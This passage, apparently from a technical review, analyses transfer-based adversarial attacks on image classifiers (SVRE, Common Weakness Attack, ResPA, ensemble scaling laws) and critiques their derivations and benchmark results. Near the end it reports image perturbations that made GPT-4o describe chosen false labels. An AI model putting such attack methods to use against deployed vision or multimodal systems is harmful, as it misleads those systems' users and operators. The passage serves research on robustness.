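The gain seems to come from the averaging rather than from taking fewer steps. Many small steps are supposed to overfit the surrogate, but when the same group ran plain I-FGSM with five steps, it reached 58.7% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and 15.9% in the other direction, which is no better than the 100-step attack.

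A second possible objection is that averaging may help by leading the image to a flatter region of the loss surface, not by improving the direction of each step. The one-step version of the attack can separate these explanations, because it computes its only gradient around the original image and has no later steps in which to seek out a flat region. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, averaging 100 copies raised one-step transfer from 71.6% to 90.0% for images made on a ResNet-20 and tested on a DenseNet, so a better direction was enough to produce a large gain.

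Averaging did little to improve transfer from a poor surrogate. Adversarial examples made on LeNet, an old, small network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fooled the DenseNet 28.7% of the time without averaging and 29.0% with it.

With five plain steps, examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 almost four times as often as examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. Alignment cannot explain this difference, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. In the formula from Demontis's group, the difference would have to come from $S$, with VGG-13 the more vulnerable target. But examples made on ResNet-101 fooled VGG-13 slightly less often than they fooled DenseNet-121 (41.6% against 46.9%), so VGG-13 seems to be more a bad source than an easy target. Averaging doubled VGG-13's success rate against DenseNet-121 but did not close the gap, so roughness can be at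 most part of the reason.

Averaging and momentum worked better together than either did alone. In attacks transferred from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, momentum alone succeeded 28.4% of the time, averaging alone 44.7% and the two together 60.9%. The comparison is uneven because averaging used 20 gradients at every step and momentum used one. Averaging also helped targeted attacks made on several surrogates. VGG-16 predicted the chosen label for 2.6% of the examples made on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 together without averaging, and for 14.1% with it, again using 20 times as many gradients.

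### One ResNet-50 against twelve other models

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests these methods and many newer ones under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. ResNet-50 is the only surrogate unless an attack requires something else. The targets include three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Five more targets have some defence against adversarial examples. With 1,000 images, sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way.

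These are the untargeted success rates for eight attacks on ResNet-50 itself and four of the undefended targets. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
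| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |
| AWT | 98.6% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 60.0% | 81.3% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

I-FGSM fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, but it fooled ViT only 7.5% of the time. That 7.5% may include photographs that ViT gets wrong without any attack, because the benchmark counts every misclassification. The other iterative attacks fooled ResNet-50 about as often, or slightly less often, but transferred far better.

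However, success rates on the surrogate distinguish attacks poorly once they near 100%. MI-FGSM might transfer better because it raises the surrogate's loss more than I-FGSM does, and their success rates of 99.9% and 99.6% would not show this. The comparison between FGSM and I-FGSM doesn't have this problem, because FGSM fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate, only half as often as I-FGSM did. It still fooled all seven undefended held-out networks more often, and it fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50. The benchmark's published averages, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, understate the difference because they include ResNet-50. Without it, they are 28.7% and 21.7%.

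FGSM may do better partly because it distorts the image more. I-FGSM moves a pixel value by the full 16 levels only if its derivative keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If the sign changed at random, the value would typically end about five levels from where it began. A rough surface therefore makes I-FGSM use less of the allowed change, as well as misdirecting it, so two attacks under the same cap can alter an image by quite different amounts. However, I-FGSM beat FGSM for most pairs of networks in the 2018 experiments, which used larger steps of five levels.

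VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient in MI-FGSM by adding the average gradient at random nearby points minus the gradient at the current image. As Wang and colleagues write it, the current gradient cancels out and only the local average remains. This is essentially the 2018 method with momentum, and it raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%. GRA (Gradient Relevance Attack) also samples nearby points. It uses their average to correct the current gradient and penalises changes of sign from one step to the next, and it reached 46.3%. One of the attacks that look for flat regions, using similar sampling, reached 68.4%.

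OPS gathers gradients from copies of the image that it has transformed as well as randomly perturbed. It reached 90.6% on ViT, far above any result from noise alone, perhaps because transforming an image shifts the surrogate's attention in ways that resemble the differences between networks.

Other attacks change the surrogate instead of the way they sample it. AWT (Adversarial Weight Tuning) adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack to make its loss surface smoother. DRA (Distribution Relevant Attack) trains the surrogate further so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. A step against such a gradient makes the image less typical of its class, which should make any accurate classifier more likely to misclassify it. Of the iterative attacks in the table, DRA had the lowest success rate on ResNet-50 and the second-highest on ViT, although the extra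 training means the network that supplied its gradients differs slightly from the standard ResNet-50. A third method, Model Alignment, trains the surrogate so that its predictions agree with those of a second network, and its success rate on ViT was only 38.4%.

The sampling attacks succeed partly because they compute more gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues ask that future papers report this extra computation. An attacker with a fixed amount of computing must choose between more samples and more networks. Against ViT, the two approaches did almost equally well. VMI-FGSM using ResNet-50 alone succeeded 31.9% of the time, and a plain ensemble attack using four convolutional networks succeeded 32.2% of the time.

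## Two attacks that change how surrogate gradients are combined

The plain ensemble's modest result against ViT may mean that averaging loses much of what the extra surrogates could contribute. Two attacks keep the surrogates but combine their gradients differently. SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) uses one surrogate at a time and corrects its gradient for how it differs from the average. The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) searches for an image close to an optimum of every surrogate and in a flat region of their loss surfaces.

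### How SVRE works

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, suspected that plain averaging overfits an ensemble, much as I-FGSM overfits a single network. They found very low cosine similarity between the signs of several networks' gradients at a sampled image, as Liu's group had with raw gradients. They argued that an attack that ignores these differences ends in a poor local optimum.

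The SVRE attack adapts SVRG, a method for training models on large datasets. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, while the gradient from one random example is quick to compute but noisy. SVRG occasionally computes the full gradient and uses it to correct the noisy gradients in between. SVRE does the same with surrogate models in place of training examples.

Each step of the attack has an outer and an inner part. The outer part computes the ensemble's average gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$. The inner part makes a copy of the image, $\tilde x_0 = x_t$, and moves it $M$ times. Before each move it picks a surrogate $k$ at random and computes a corrected gradient:

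$$\tilde g_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m, y) - \big(\nabla_x J_k(x_t, y) - g^{ens}\big)$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which surrogate $k$'s gradient differed from the average gradient at the start of the loop. The attack adds $\tilde g_m$ to an inner running total and moves the copy along the sign of that total. After $M$ moves it discards the copy, adds the inner total to the usual MI-FGSM momentum, and moves the real image by one ordinary step.

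In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradients were $(3,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, with average $(1,1.5)$. Suppose that after a few inner moves they have become $(2,1)$ and $(-1,3)$. The correction turns $(2,1)$ into $(0,1.5)$ if the attack draws the first model, and $(-1,3)$ into $(1,2.5)$ if it draws the second. The uncorrected and corrected pairs both average to $(0.5,2)$, the true average gradient at the new image, but the corrected gradients are much closer together. The match is exact when the attacker averages losses. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the plain attack averaged logits, and if SVRE's outer gradient did too, the match was only approximate.

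### What SVRE gained

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and ten outer steps. Xiong's group held out each of four ordinary networks (three from the Inception family and one ResNet) in turn and made examples on the other three. They also used all four as surrogates against three adversarially trained networks, which had learned from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. SVRE took four inner steps per surrogate, and its results are averages over five random runs.

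The table gives average success rates on the held-out models. TIM makes MI-FGSM less sensitive to small shifts of the image, and SI-TI-DIM adds random resizing and scaled copies.

| Base attack | Ordinary models, plain averaging | Ordinary models, SVRE | Adversarially trained, plain averaging | Adversarially trained, SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8% | 79.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1% | 93.6% | 44.0% | 54.2% |
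| TIM | 86.0% | 91.3% | 67.1% | 84.4% |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 97.4% |

SVRE beat plain averaging in every pairing, although there was little room for improvement with SI-TI-DIM. Against nine models with other defences, SVRE raised MI-FGSM's average from 48.8% to 56.0%.

Success rates on the surrogates were near 100% for both methods, so Xiong's group also plotted the loss. The two methods reached similar losses on the surrogates, but SVRE reached a much higher loss on held-out models. SVRE therefore seems to narrow the generalisation gap and leave the optimisation gap largely unchanged.

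This takes much more computation. With four surrogates and 16 inner moves, each outer step takes 36 gradient computations instead of four, because every inner move needs surrogate $k$'s gradient at both the copy and the original. (Storing the gradients at $x_t$, which don't change during the loop, would save at least a third of this.) To check whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, the group gave plain MI-FGSM more steps, up to the same total of 360 gradients, but its success on the adversarially trained models gradually fell.

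That comparison rules out extra steps as the explanation, but it doesn't show that variance reduction is the reason. The correction removes noise that comes from drawing surrogates at random, and plain averaging has no such noise because it uses every surrogate at every step. The correction also doesn't make the surrogates agree at any given image. It explains how SVRE can work with one surrogate per inner move, but not why SVRE transfers better than an attack that uses them all.

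The distance the inner loop covers may matter more. Each inner move can change a pixel value by 1.6 levels, so 16 moves could change it by 25.6 without the budget's limit of 16. The inner total weights all 16 gradients equally, and many come from images well ahead of the current one. SVRE therefore resembles the averaging over noisy copies that helped single surrogates so much, except that its sample points lie along an uphill path. Using the full average gradient at every inner move would distinguish between the two explanations, but Xiong's group did not report that test.

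### The bound behind the Common Weakness Attack

Chen and colleagues began from a formula for the loss on models the attacker has never seen. They wrote the attack as a minimisation, so let $L_i = -J_i$ for model $i$. Let $p_i$ be the local minimum of $L_i$ nearest to the image $x$, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is zero at a smooth minimum, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

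$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

The attacker wants this to be low on average over the class of models. Chen's group set the first term aside, arguing that local optima have nearly the same value as the global one. The proofs they cite are about training network weights, not searching for images. Mądry's group claims that different maxima within the budget reach similar losses, which supports the argument better.

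The second term contains both the curvature of the surface and the distance to the optimum. To separate them, write $\|H_i\|_F$ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is small when the surface is flat. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\,\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

and the right-hand side equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\|H_i\|_F,\ \|x-p_i\|_2^2\big)$$

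Chen's group assumed that the covariance is zero, which leaves flatness multiplied by squared distance. An image for which both factors are small is what they called a common weakness. (Their theorem states the assumption for the distance itself, but the proof needs it for the squared distance.)

They defended the assumption that flatness and distance are independent by saying that flatness describes the shape of a surface and distance describes its position. They did not measure the covariance, and the bound can fail if it is positive. Suppose two models have curvature norms of 1 and 9. If their squared distances are 9 and 1, the average product is 9, and the bound gives $5 \times 5 = 25$, which is valid but loose. If the squared distances are 1 and 9, the bound is still 25, but the average product is 41.

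A negative covariance seems more likely. On a rough surface, local optima are close together and sharply curved, so high curvature should tend to occur with short distances. The bound would then still hold, but flattening the surface could lengthen the distances, so an attacker could not safely reduce curvature or distance while ignoring the other. The covariance could still be positive for the hardest targets to transfer to, which are sharply curved models whose optima lie far from those of the surrogates.

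The expansion itself is a bigger problem. The ResNets among the surrogates are piecewise linear, and inside one linear region the logarithm of the true class's probability is a concave function of the image. An isolated minimum must therefore lie on a boundary, either between two regions or at the edge of the budget, where the Hessian may not exist or the gradient may not be zero.

### From distance to gradient agreement

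An attacker cannot easily compute the distance to each $p_i$, so Chen's group looked for a substitute. If the quadratic approximation holds, surrogate $i$'s gradient at $x$ is $g_i = H_i(x-p_i)$, and therefore $x-p_i = H_i^{-1}g_i$. Let $C$ be the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$ among the $n$ surrogates. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|x-p_i\|_2^2 \le \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i}\|g_i\|_2^2$$

Now suppose that $x$ is an optimum of the averaged loss, so the surrogates' gradients add up to zero. Expanding the squared length of that sum gives

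$$0 = \sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2 + 2\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j$$

Substituting this into the bound produces the result they wanted:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|x-p_i\|_2^2 \le -\frac{2C}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j$$

A larger total dot product between the surrogates' gradients therefore gives a smaller bound on the distance. However, for a piecewise-linear network with 1,000 classes, the Hessian inside a linear region has rank at most 999, while the input has 150,528 pixel values. The Hessian therefore has no inverse, so $C$ is infinite and the bound does not limit the distance.

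Even where the inverse exists, the result does not favour gradients that point the same way. At an optimum of the averaged loss for two surrogates, the gradients are either both zero or exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1. Their dot product can rise only if both gradients get shorter. Chen's group replaced the dot product with the cosine because large gradients made the original version incompatible with their flatness step, but the cosine ignores length, which is all that could change in the two-model case. The derivation is best read as motivation for the attack, which has to be judged by experiments.

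### One step back, then each surrogate in turn

CWA has two components. One adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains networks to end in flat regions of the training loss. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the averaged logits and moves the image a short distance $r$ in the direction that makes the attack worse. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at this worse image and uses it to move forward. The backward move raises $L$ more for an image in a narrow dip than for one in a wide basin, so repeated steps should favour wide basins. In the experiments, $r$ was about one colour level.

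The other component, the cosine similarity encourager (CSE), visits the surrogates in sequence. It moves the image along the first surrogate's gradient, computes the second surrogate's gradient at the new position, and so on through the ensemble. Each gradient has its length scaled to 1 before it enters a running total. With a small inner step $\beta$, the gradient from surrogate $i$ is approximately

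$$g_i' \approx g_i - \beta H_i \sum_{j<i}\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|_2}$$

The extra term arises because the earlier surrogates have already moved the image. The derivative of $g_i\cdot g_j$ with respect to the image is $H_i g_j + H_j g_i$, so a small step along this sum makes the two gradients agree more. The whole sequence, averaged over the possible orders of the surrogates, lowers the losses and raises the cosines between gradients.

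CWA combines SAM and CSE by making SAM's backward move, then running the CSE sequence in place of the forward move. The attacker adds the total displacement to a momentum term, then takes one sign step of 3.2 levels from the original position.

The argument for CSE requires $\beta$ to approach zero, but Chen's group set it to 50. If $\beta$ uses the same 0–1 pixel scale as their other step sizes, 50 is about twice the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation the budget allows, which is about 24. Clipping would then determine much of the result, and the small-step argument would hardly apply to the attack they ran.

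### Six surrogates and 31 other models

The main experiment again used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The surrogates were four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained vision transformer, XCiT-S12. The 31 targets were 13 ordinary convolutional networks, three ordinary vision transformers, eight adversarially trained networks and seven models with other defences, such as compressing the image or removing noise before classification.

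The table averages the success rates that Chen and colleagues published for each target, and its last row gives their count of gradient computations per surrogate. Every attack in the table uses momentum.

| Targets | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | SVRE | SAM alone | CSE alone | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 convolutional | 86.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| 3 vision transformers | 63.8% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 73.2% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
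| 8 adversarially trained | 37.2% | 48.3% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| 7 other defences | 87.2% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| All 31 | 71.6% | 80.9% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Gradients per surrogate | 10 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

CWA's largest gains came against adversarially trained networks. On XCiT-L12, a larger relative of the XCiT surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded 19.8% of the time, SVRE 26.7% and CWA 71.7%. The figures for the seven other defences are less informative because six of them use a ResNet-50 classifier, and an ordinary ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates. MI-FGSM already fooled four of those six at least 95% of the time.

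Nearly all of CWA's advantage came from CSE. Adding the SAM step to CSE doubled the number of gradients and raised the overall average by 0.1 points. Without momentum, the combination did worse than CSE alone on all 16 ordinary models and better on all eight adversarially trained ones.

CSE achieved the same lead over MI-FGSM as CWA did, with no more gradients than MI-FGSM, so CWA's doubled computation does not explain its lead. Chen's group also found that CWA with five steps beat MI-FGSM and two of its variants at every number of steps they tried.

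SVRE improved on MI-FGSM for all 31 targets, but the comparison with CWA may be unfair to SVRE. With six surrogates, the settings Xiong's group recommended require 24 inner moves per step, or 90 gradients per surrogate over ten steps. Chen's group listed 30 gradients, which would mean only six inner moves per step. They either miscounted or ran SVRE with a shorter inner loop than recommended. The published running times don't settle which, because VMI-FGSM is listed at 2.1 seconds and another attack with the same number of gradients at 18.5.

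### Why one component did most of the work

A second experiment, using only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, helps to explain CSE's success. These are the averages for the two groups of targets on which CSE had gained the most:

| Targets, with ResNet surrogates only | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | SVRE | SAM alone | CSE alone | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vision transformers | 58.3% | 83.5% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
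| 8 adversarially trained | 34.8% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.7% |

Without the two adversarially trained surrogates, CSE lost almost all its advantage over MI-FGSM against adversarially trained targets and did worse than MI-FGSM against the transformers. MI-FGSM, which uses plain averaging, lost only 2.4 and 5.5 points, so it had gained much less from those surrogates than CSE had.

Chen's group attributed this to the majority of surrogates in a plain ensemble outweighing the one that resembles the target. A simple mechanism could be differences in gradient length. When logits are averaged, surrogates with steep gradients dominate the sum, whereas CSE scales each surrogate's gradient before adding it, so each has a similar influence. This scaling could explain the results even if CSE did nothing to make the gradients agree. An attack that averaged the scaled gradients at a single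 image would test this, but Chen's group did not include one.

Their measurements show only a slight improvement in gradient agreement. The average cosine between surrogates' and targets' gradients rose from 0.024 with MI-FGSM to 0.032 with CWA, and the average between the surrogates' own gradients rose from 0.185 to 0.193. The surrogate-only averages may include each surrogate paired with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. If so, the averages between different surrogates were about 0.02 and 0.03, close to those between surrogates and targets. Such small changes could still matter over ten steps, but they are unlikely to explain why the success rate doubled.

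Chen's group made printable patches meant to hide people from two surrogate object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and judged them by mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy that a successful attack lowers. The six other detectors averaged 37.4 against a patch made with averaged losses and 12.4 against one made with CWA. The averaged-loss patch looked much like one made on YOLOv5 alone, and the group suspected that YOLOv5 had supplied nearly all the information. But YOLOv3 scored 34.2 against the YOLOv5 patch and 8.1 against the averaged-loss patch. YOLOv3 had clearly contributed something, so YOLOv5's dominance can explain at most part of why averaging did worse.

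The size of the budget also matters. With the six original surrogates and a budget of 4/255, CWA fooled ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, 35.8% of the time, compared with 40.4% for MI-FGSM and 48.7% for the SAM step alone. The three attacks ranked in the same order on the Swin transformer.

### The dispute about flatness

Xiong's group attributed poor transfer to variance between the surrogates' gradients. Chen's group replied that lower variance does not always improve transfer, citing 2021 work by Yang and colleagues on ensemble defences, but measured no variances themselves. They proposed that an attack should instead seek flatness and closeness to each surrogate's optimum. In their own results, SVRE beat plain averaging on every target. This is only weak evidence for the variance explanation, because SVRE's success may come from looking ahead.

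The evidence that flatness helps transfer is more direct. The SAM step alone beat MI-FGSM on all 31 targets, and it still helped against transformers when every surrogate was a ResNet. Chen's group also plotted the losses of four adversarially trained networks around finished examples. The curves were flatter around CWA's examples than around MI-FGSM's, and the networks' optima lay closer together. Both properties changed at once, so the plots can't show which one improved transfer. SAM also used twice as many gradients as MI-FGSM, and part of its gain may come from sampling a second point.

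Fan and colleagues argued in 2024 that flatness alone does not determine how well an example transfers. The bound from Chen's group is consistent with this, because it multiplies flatness by distance. If a target's optimum is far away, an image can be in a wide, flat region of the surrogates' losses and still leave the target's prediction correct. The experimental results are also consistent with it. SAM raised the average across the 31 targets by 6 points and CSE raised it by 19, while adding SAM to CSE gave almost no further gain.

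Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, object to the way attacks measure flatness. The usual test compares the loss at an image with the loss a short distance away along the current gradient. The gradient tends to point towards any unusually sharp spot nearby. An attack can then flatten mainly that spot and leave the rest of the neighbourhood steep, so the surface is less flat than the test suggests.

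Their attack, ResPA, keeps a running average $e_t$ of past gradients and looks along a different direction. After simplification, their formula for it is

$$g^{res} = \theta\,\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y) - e_t\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the decay factor of the running average. The direction depends on how the gradient has changed, so a slope that has persisted for many steps largely cancels. At each step ResPA samples five points around the image and maximises a weighted sum of the loss at each point and the loss a short distance from it along $-g^{res}$.

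Peng's group tested ResPA on an ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 with averaged logits. On average over the five held-out models, MI-FGSM succeeded 74.8% of the time, VMI-FGSM 86.9%, and TPA, the earlier attack from Fan's group, 90.8%. PGN, which looks for flat maxima using the older test, reached 93.2%, and ResPA reached 93.5%. The evaluation used only 1,000 images, so the difference between PGN and ResPA is too small to mean much. If the older test often gave wrong results because of sharp spots, correcting for them should have raised the success rate more.

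TPA's lower score is not good evidence against Fan's argument either. Peng's group limited every sampling attack to five samples, which may not suit them all equally, and TPA did better than PGN in a separate test on systems that recognise people across cameras. Comparing attacks is also a poor way to test whether flatness causes transfer, because these attacks differ in many other ways. Peng's group did vary the weight on the nearby point's loss within ResPA. Transfer held up well for weights between 0.2 and 0.9 but fell sharply above 0.9, where the loss at the sampled point itself has almost no weight.

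## From one surrogate to sixty-four

The ensemble attacks described so far used at most six surrogates, although an attacker can download hundreds of trained classifiers. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried ensembles of up to 64. The joint first authors are Huanran Chen, who also led the work on CWA, and Chuan Liu, who is not the Yanpei Liu whose group introduced the ensemble attack. They posted the paper in November 2024 and last revised it in June 2025, and its versions make conflicting claims about adversarially trained targets.

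### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

The 64 surrogates came from two public libraries of trained models, Torchvision and Timm, and ranged from AlexNet to recent vision transformers. The seven held-out classifiers belonged to three other families: Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. Every attack was targeted, using 100 images and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). Each attack ran for 40 steps and could change the image by up to 8/255, half the usual limit. The group doubled the ensemble size from 1 to 64, choosing the members at random each time.

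The main attack, SSA-CWA, averages each surrogate's gradient over several copies of the image altered in the frequency domain, then moves the image along each surrogate's averaged gradient in turn, as CWA does. It succeeded 67% of the time on average over two target labels and three held-out models, compared with 53% for CWA without the copies. It also needs far more computation than a ten-step attack on one surrogate, which takes ten gradients per image. With 64 surrogates, 40 steps take 2,560 gradients per image, multiplied by the number of copies.

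Chuan Liu's group summarised the results with a formula in which $T$ is the number of surrogates and ASR is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Since $\log 1 = 0$, $C$ is the predicted success rate for a single surrogate. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same amount, $\alpha \log 2$. The group reported a total improvement of over 30% against ordinary classifiers. If that means percentage points gained between one surrogate and 64, each of the six doublings added about five points.

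The mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so with success rates on a 0–1 scale, the line typically missed by five or six percentage points. For a single target label, using only 100 images gives a standard error of up to five points. The random choice of surrogates adds more error, especially in small ensembles, where results differed widely between selections. The line therefore fits about as well as the experiment could show, but many gentle curves would fit about as well.

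The group also proposed that targets with the same architecture share the same $\alpha$, but seven targets from three families are weak evidence for that. The individual results fit the more familiar pattern that adversarial examples transfer better to models similar to the surrogates. In the comparison of SSA-CWA with plain CWA, ResNeXt-50 was the easiest target. It classified 79% of the examples aimed at the label "car" as cars, compared with 65% for Swin-v2 and 58% for ConvNeXt. The surrogates included five ResNets and two Wide ResNets, all close relatives of ResNeXt.

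*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates and also found that targeted success rose with ensemble size. With 20 surrogates, the attack succeeded almost every time within 50 queries to the target. The attacker used the answers to adjust how much weight each surrogate got, so the result depends on both transfer and feedback that a pure transfer attack doesn't get.

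### Where the line has to end

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, and $\log T$ grows without limit, so the formula must fail for a large enough ensemble, but the data do not show where. Suppose the true success rate followed an S-shaped logistic curve in $\log T$, rising from 27% with one surrogate to 73% with 64. Between those two points, a straight line connecting them would stay within one percentage point of the curve, a gap far smaller than the error of the published fit. At 1,024 surrogates, however, the curve would give 91% and the line 104%.

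Chuan Liu and colleagues plot the average loss on held-out models against the number of surrogates on a logarithmic axis, and the loss falls in straight lines. Each equal drop therefore takes twice as many surrogates as the one before, which is much slower than the exponential fall they describe. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so these lines must bend as well.

The success rate may also have a ceiling below 100%, however many surrogates are used. For some photographs, there may be no image within the budget of 8 levels that a held-out model assigns to the chosen class, or none that also fools the surrogates.

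### What the theorems assume

The group motivated the experiment with two theorems about an attacker who draws surrogates at random. Let $\mathbb{L}(x)$ be the expected targeted loss over the whole class of models and $x^*$ the permitted image that minimises it. The attacker can minimise only the average loss over $T$ surrogates, which gives $\hat x$. In the first theorem, $\hat x$ approaches $x^*$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the excess loss $\mathbb{L}(\hat x) - \mathbb{L}(x^*)$ falls as $1/T$.

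The proof is the standard one for statistical estimates. At $x^*$ the expected gradient is zero, but the average of $T$ random gradients differs from zero by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Multiplying that error by the inverse of the Hessian gives the distance between the two minima. Near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the excess loss shrinks as $1/T$.

Even if every assumption held, this would not produce the fitted law. An excess loss proportional to $1/T$ halves with each doubling of $T$, so the first doubling removes half of the original excess and the sixth removes one sixty-fourth. In the fitted law, every doubling contributes equally. Chuan Liu's group say the theorems indicate convergence but are not directly related to the measured results.

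Real collections of models break the assumptions in several ways. The theorem needs independent draws from one distribution. Of the 64 surrogates, eight were RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets, five ResNets and five ViTs, so five families supplied almost half the ensemble, and nearly all the models learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Relatives tend to make the same errors. If the surrogates' deviations from the wider class have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is

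$$\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}$$

times the variance for one model. At $\rho = 0.1$, 64 surrogates are worth about nine independent ones, and no ensemble of any size is worth more than ten. Correlation matters even more for attackers who make their own surrogates cheaply. One method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, called large geometric vicinity, continues training a single network at a high learning rate and collects the models it passes through. These models share an architecture, a dataset and most of their training history.

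The theorem also assumes that the attack finds the best image for the ensemble. Forty steps may not be enough to find it, and the theorem does not cover the resulting optimisation gap, which gradient conflict would widen. The proof also sets the gradient at the minimum to zero and inverts the Hessian. With a budget as small as 8/255, the minimum may well lie at the edge of the permitted region, where the gradient need not be zero. For piecewise-linear networks, the inverse fails for the same reason as in the bound behind CWA.

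The second theorem is even less well supported, because it simplifies the first by equating the covariance of the surrogates' gradients with the Hessian of the expected loss. This identity comes from maximum-likelihood estimation, where it holds because the data are random draws from the fitted model. In an attack, the label is fixed and the models are random, so there is no reason to expect the identity to hold. For example, if a two-class model's logit is linear in the image with gradient $w$, and the model gives the target label a probability of 0.9, the squared gradient is $0.01\,ww^\top$ but the Hessian is $0.09\,ww^\top$.

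From this identity the group derived an excess loss of about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $T$ the number of surrogates. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side and 64 surrogates, the excess is 1,176, whereas a classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of only 6.9. Bringing the predicted excess down to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates, so the formula applies only to ensembles far larger than anyone can assemble.

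### Defended classifiers and a reversed conclusion

The 2025 revision reports that the logarithmic trend also holds for six defended classifiers. Two were trained on adversarial examples. The other four process the image before classifying it: one reduces the number of colour levels, one applies JPEG compression, one uses a trained denoiser called HGD, and one, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. Larger ensembles of ordinary surrogates raised the attack's success rate by more than 70% against HGD, more than 30% against DiffPure and more than 20% against the adversarially trained models. Chuan Liu's group concluded that the trend holds for defences in general.

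An earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion for adversarial training. The group tested the examples on nine models from the leaderboard of RobustBench, a standard robustness benchmark, and counted a success whenever a model labeled the altered image differently from the original. The success rate stayed about the same however many surrogates the attack used. The group explained that adversarially trained models rely on different features of the image, and that scaling works only when targets and surrogates come from the same distribution.

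The results may not conflict. The nine leaderboard models were probably harder targets than the two in the revision, one trained on single-step FGSM examples and the other on examples transferred from other networks. The success criterion also differed. If small disturbances of any kind change a robust model's label on some images, counting any change of label as a success will give a constant success rate even when nothing transfers.

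The earlier, narrower conclusion fits better with what Chen's group had found with CWA, which did about twice as well against adversarially trained targets when the surrogates included two adversarially trained models. All 64 surrogates in the scaling experiment had ordinary training. Adding more of them reduces the error from sampling ordinary models, but it cannot add features that ordinary models do not use.

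The choice of surrogates also mattered in attacks on multimodal language models, which can describe images. Chuan Liu's group attacked commercial models of 2024 using 12 CLIP image encoders, which are trained to match pictures with captions, as surrogates instead of classifiers. With a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o's description mentioned the target label for 99% of the images aimed at "cat", 97% for "bird", 91% for "ship", 89% for "deer" and 52% for "car". The paper's headline figure of over 90% therefore holds for three of the five labels, and the average is 86%.

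### Why the average gradient gets shorter

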